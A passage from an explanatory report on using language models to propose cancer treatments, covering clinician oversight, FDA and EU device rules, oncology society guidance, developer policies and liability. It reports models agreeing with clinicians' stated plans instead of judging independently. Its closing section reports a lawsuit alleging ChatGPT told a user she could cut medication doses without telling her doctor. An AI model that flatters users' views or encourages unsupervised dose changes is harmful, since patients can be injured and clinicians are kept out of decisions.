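Doctors' opinions can also influence the AI's answer. Doctors in the second-opinion group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The researchers had told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently first, but in 48% of a sample of 29 cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the doctor hadn't yet given an opinion, the figure was 3%. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models with good and deliberately poor advice from clinicians, and found that the advice could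 make their recommendations better or worse. If an oncologist writes "I'm planning to use drug X, do you agree?", the model's agreement may be very weak evidence that the plan is sound.

A better arrangement is for the oncologist and the model to form their opinions separately. The oncologist writes down a plan, and the model works from the same patient record in a separate chat that doesn't include the plan. Someone then compares the two and investigates any difference that could affect the patient. If the oncologist changes the plan, the record should include the fact or source that justified the change. Chanda and colleagues similarly suggest testing systems that require an explicit check before a doctor revises an answer, and that show whether a source proves a claim or is merely about the same subject.

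This wouldn't catch an error that both the oncologist and the model make. It also wouldn't catch an error in the patient's record, such as the wrong cancer subtype, so at least one person should check the most important facts against the original reports. For datopotamab deruxtecan, these would include the EGFR mutation, earlier treatments and any history of lung inflammation.

### Cost, access and disagreement

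Thorough checking is slow. The review of the Brazilian breast cancer proposals took an hour and a half per answer, and at that rate an oncologist could check about five in a working day. No hospital could spend that long on every patient, but an oncologist who already knows the patient needs to check only the facts and sources on which the choice of drug depends. Recording a judgement first seems to add little time. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added about a minute per case, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

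Konzmann and colleagues suggest matching the level of review to the risk. A hospital could use a model to draft summaries with ordinary quality checks, and have a clinician review its advice on routine cases before the meeting. For rare cancers and complicated plans, they don't think the evidence supports using a model even as an adviser without substantial human oversight. This approach depends on someone recognising which cases are routine, and a missing fact can make a complicated case look simple.

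Many patients can't get this kind of review. *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams*, a study from Bosnia and Herzegovina, describes a shortage of cancer specialists and uneven access to evidence-based care in many low- and middle-income countries. Markman says that even in the United States, most doctors who put cancer questions to AI aren't oncologists. For patients whose only doctor is a general physician, a good model might be the best available source of specialist knowledge, and insisting on a tumour board could leave them without a second opinion.

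There is a strong argument for letting general doctors use these tools, but these doctors are less likely than specialists to catch the tools' mistakes. In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions did the most damage among inexperienced readers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation with 20 radiology residents, also found that more training gave strong protection against wrong suggestions. A reasonable compromise is for the local doctor to prepare the case with a model, then send it to a specialist or a remote tumour board for decisions that would be hard to reverse. The local doctor can still examine the patient and monitor the treatment.

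Specialists don't always agree on what counts as an error. Rieke and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Treatment Recommendations by Molecular Tumor Boards Worldwide*, sent the same fictional patients to several boards and received different recommendations. In the Bosnian study, four oncologists rated how well ChatGPT's advice matched a board's decisions, and their ratings agreed only modestly. One board might therefore approve a proposal that another would reject.

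A board split between two reasonable treatments can record both, with the reasons for each, and let the patient choose. Disagreement is more serious when one specialist thinks a drug is suitable and another thinks it could kill the patient. Before anyone gives the drug, the treating doctor should find out what evidence or fact about the patient the two specialists are judging differently, because neither a majority vote nor model output that supports one side settles the question.

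## What regulators, medical societies and developers require

American and European law doesn't require anyone to check an AI treatment proposal before a patient reads it. Regulators control the software instead, and their strictest rules apply only if it counts as a medical device. The developer of a device that could do serious harm usually has to show that it is safe and works before selling it. Developers can release software that isn't a medical device without showing a regulator how often its advice is wrong.

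### The American test

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance now in force, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
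2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis, clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The ban on analysing patterns has a large effect in cancer care because the FDA counts gene sequences and data files of a tumour's variants as patterns. A program that reads such a file to find mutations or judge their relevance is therefore a device. But if an oncologist types in the result of an FDA-authorised EGFR test, a program can list the approved lung cancer drugs that go with that test and still be exempt, even if both programs name the same drug.

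Exempt software can list and rank treatments. A single instruction to give one drug fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It made this change in revised guidance issued on 6 January 2026, which it replaced with another version on 29 January. The four conditions didn't change, because the 2016 law sets them.

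The guidance's examples of exempt software that lists cancer drugs all involve FDA-approved drugs, so it is unclear how the FDA would treat a tool that suggests off-label drugs based on case reports. The FDA expects exempt software to use well-accepted sources, which generally include peer-reviewed clinical studies. That standard might not have excluded the ivermectin and mebendazole survey while it was still in a peer-reviewed journal.

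### A tool for oncologists and a chatbot for patients

| Condition | Tool for oncologists | Chatbot advising a patient |
|---|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | Met if it uses written reports, but not if it reads scans or raw genetic data | Not met if it interprets an uploaded scan |
| Medical information | Met if it uses guidelines and clinical studies | Doubtful if it uses clinics' advertising |
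| Recommendations go to a professional | Met if it offers options | Not met |
| A professional can review the basis | Met if it explains its sources and reasoning well enough | Not met, because the user isn't a professional |

Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Yet MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. This is mainly because a product's legal status depends on its intended use, which regulators judge largely from the maker's claims. A company that sold patients an app for choosing cancer drugs would probably be selling a device. A general chatbot can write the same proposal, but its maker offers it for many uses, such as recipes and computer code. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules for some patient software that it considers low-risk.

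Tools built by patients and carers are harder to classify. Their creators usually share them free on sites such as GitHub, as Flinn explains, and don't present them as a substitute for the care team. But a program that ranks drugs for one person's tumour looks much more like treatment advice than one that tracks blood counts.

### What counts as independent review

One of the FDA's examples is software that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs using a database of clinical studies. To be exempt, it should explain how it selected the studies and identify the full report of each one. It should summarise each study's strength, including the number of patients, the outcomes, the comparison group and whether the researchers randomised patients. It should also show the oncologist the warnings on the drug's label and which studies best match the patient. In another example, about kidney disease, the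 software indicates whether the patient's record lacked any expected information.

These recommendations would prevent several of the problems that summaries cause. In the invented stomach cancer trial, an oncologist who saw the outcomes and the comparison group would know that drug X delayed progression but didn't help patients live longer.

At a town hall on 11 March, an FDA official said that a tool using a language model may meet the review condition if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to check the basis for its recommendations. The agency has no specific advice on how developers should test this with users, but it may ask for such tests if it has doubts, according to the town hall transcript (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026).

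This condition is weak because a developer can meet it by making review possible, whether or not doctors do it. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, so it doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions. But it assumes that professionals have enough time and training for less urgent ones, and choosing a cancer drug is usually one of those. An oncologist with ten minutes between appointments can't do a review that took an hour and a half per answer in the Brazilian breast cancer study. Visible sources can also mislead doctors. In the skin disease experiment, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one.

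The guidance's definition of health professionals also includes pharmacists, nurses and clinical social workers. A developer could therefore aim a cancer tool at people who know little about oncology, though the developer would have to show that these users could understand the evidence.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but as of September 2026 none used generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. On 18 August, it published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative AI devices. On its web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA describes the paper as a request for early feedback that changes no policy.

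Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the FDA's paper bases risk on how strongly the software directs someone to act and how much harm a wrong answer could do. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier because they are less able to judge an answer's reliability. The agency also raises the possibility that a chatbot's advice becomes more directive as a conversation goes on. For example, a patient might begin by asking what osimertinib does and, twenty messages later, ask whether to stop taking it, a change that a test using only single questions would miss.

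The FDA suggests assessing these devices somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, by testing their knowledge and safety and then confirming the results with clinical evidence. This evidence could come from "shadow deployment", in which software runs alongside normal care without affecting it, as HemaGuide did for a month. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the developer monitored it more closely afterwards. That would be risky for cancer treatment proposals, because it may take months to find out that a treatment was wrong, and a developer may never learn that a patient turned down chemotherapy after using its product.

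Software can also change after approval. Many medical tools use a model from another company, which may update it at any time, so a tool that passed its tests in March could give different advice in June. The FDA wants to know how developers would detect such changes.

*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by Covington, another law firm, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices, the most important question for a patient using ChatGPT. The firm thinks formal policy could be several months or years away. Comments on the FDA's paper closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The American Medical Association wants oversight that depends on a device's risk.

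### Two sets of rules in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, whether software is a device also depends on the purpose its manufacturer gives it. A program that only stores or searches documents generally isn't a device, but one that uses a patient's details to recommend treatment generally is. The regulation has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a professional can review, so an oncologist's tool that is exempt in the United States may be a device in the EU.

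Software that informs treatment decisions usually belongs to class IIa or higher, and to class III, the highest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess devices, must examine software in any of these classes before a company can sell it. A tool that proposes cancer drugs could easily fall into one of the higher classes.

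Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the AI Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by a notified body. The manufacturer must then meet the Act's requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, among others, as well as those of the device regulation.

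The EU has postponed these extra requirements through an amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). High-risk AI in medical devices and other regulated products now has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a separate date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education. A cancer treatment tool that is a medical device has until 2028, although some articles mention only the 2027 date. The European Parliament says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. The device regulation already applies to these tools and will continue to apply during the delay.

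Device manufacturers had lobbied for a single set of rules, but lawmakers refused. As a partial concession, they let the European Commission limit the AI Act's requirements where device law already contains similar ones, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. Neither change would much affect general chatbots, which can stay outside device law in Europe too if their makers don't give them a medical purpose.

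### Advice from oncology societies

ESMO (2025) released its first guidance on language models in October 2025. Twenty experts developed it between November 2024 and February 2025, according to *ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025). They reviewed the literature and used a Delphi process, in which experts rate proposed statements over several rounds until enough agree. The guidance divides the tools into three types.

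| Type of tool | Examples | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Used by patients | Chatbots for education or symptoms | Supplement care within a supervised system, protect data and refer problems to a clinician |
| Used by clinicians | Treatment suggestions, notes and translation | Formal validation, clear limitations and a person accountable for each decision |
| Running in the background | Extracting data from records, summaries and trial matching | Testing before use, continued monitoring and new tests when the data or processes change |

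ESMO wants clinicians to know when AI systems are running in the background. If software has already summarised a patient's record, an oncologist may not realise that it left out a heart attack.

ESMO Daily Reporter's *Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology* warns that these models can introduce biases or oversights into cancer care and can give patients less accurate and less tailored advice. The requirements for patient tools make sense for a hospital's own chatbot, where a nurse can follow up a worrying message, but they don't help someone who asks a general chatbot at home with no clinician supervising. ESMO's guidance is also not legally binding, and expert agreement doesn't show that following it prevents harm.

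The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) published general principles for AI in 2024, including transparency, accountability and human-centred use. Its May 2025 statement covers AI in prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. The ASCO Post's *ASCO and AI in Oncology Rooted in Human-Centered Care* lists ASCO's concerns, including secret algorithms that doctors and patients can't challenge and AI that overrides clinical judgement. ASCO also fears that an insurer's reviewer will favour the software's output over the judgement of the patient's doctor. These systems don't propose treatments, but they can stop a patient from getting the one that an oncologist or tumour board chose.

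### Developers' terms and disclaimers

The OpenAI usage policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibit using the company's products for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, replied that ChatGPT's behaviour hadn't changed. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a health feature that could use a person's own medical records, which it said was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

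That feature is in tension with that policy. People connect their records because they want answers that fit their own case, and a patient who then asks what to try next is asking for tailored advice. OpenAI can reasonably reply that explaining a test result or preparing questions for an appointment isn't treatment advice. But the chatbot can move from explaining a drug to recommending it in the same conversation, and the user may not notice.

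Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review certain healthcare recommendations before they reach consumers. This rule mainly applies to businesses that build products with its Claude models. In January 2026, Anthropic began letting some American subscribers connect their health records to Claude. It said Claude would acknowledge uncertainty and direct people to professionals for personal guidance, but no professional checks Claude's answers before users see them. Both companies expect professionals to be involved, but in their own apps they leave it to users to arrange this.

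In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions included a disclaimer in 2022, but only 0.97% did in 2025. Newer models may behave differently, and a model can recommend seeing a doctor without giving a formal disclaimer.

Good evidence on whether disclaimers change what people with cancer do is much harder to find. Many people in KFF's poll saw a provider after asking AI about their physical health, but they might have gone anyway. Joe Riley knew AI tools made mistakes and still trusted the Perplexity report. In the Pakistani trial, flawed suggestions seem to have misled even doctors trained to evaluate AI critically. A one-line disclaimer is unlikely to protect a frightened patient better than that training protected doctors.

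A specific warning might work better than a general one like "AI can make mistakes", which applies equally to every sentence in the answer. A warning like "This trial excluded people with lung inflammation. Have you ever had it?" gives the patient something to check.

### Who is liable

A doctor who prescribes a drug is generally responsible for that decision, even if a model suggested it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups are asking the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Holding developers responsible seems fair when the model has a hidden fault, but less fair when an oncologist approves a proposal without opening the patient's record.

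When a patient acts on a chatbot's advice alone, there may be no doctor to hold responsible. The family of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, sued OpenAI over such a case on 27 October 2026, though her illness was epilepsy rather than cancer. Wan died of a seizure, and her family alleges that ChatGPT had coached her on how to reduce the dose of her epilepsy medication (Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*).

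By 2025, Wan was reportedly exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, which she described as a friend. She also used it to write to her doctor asking for lower doses of an antidepressant. She reportedly asked whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor, and ChatGPT replied, "yes, you can absolutely do that." It called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term several medical professionals told the *New York Times* they had never heard. That exchange seems to have been about the antidepressant, but the family's main claim concerns the epilepsy drug.

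No court has ruled on these allegations. The family will probably have to show that OpenAI's product was defective or that the company was careless, and that this caused Wan's death. Causation may be hard to prove because she had been having seizures almost daily since around 2021, long before the alleged advice. OpenAI could also point to its policy on medical advice. But if ChatGPT's reply is quoted accurately, a general instruction to consult a doctor would have been little use to Wan, because the reply was that she could change her dose without telling her doctor.
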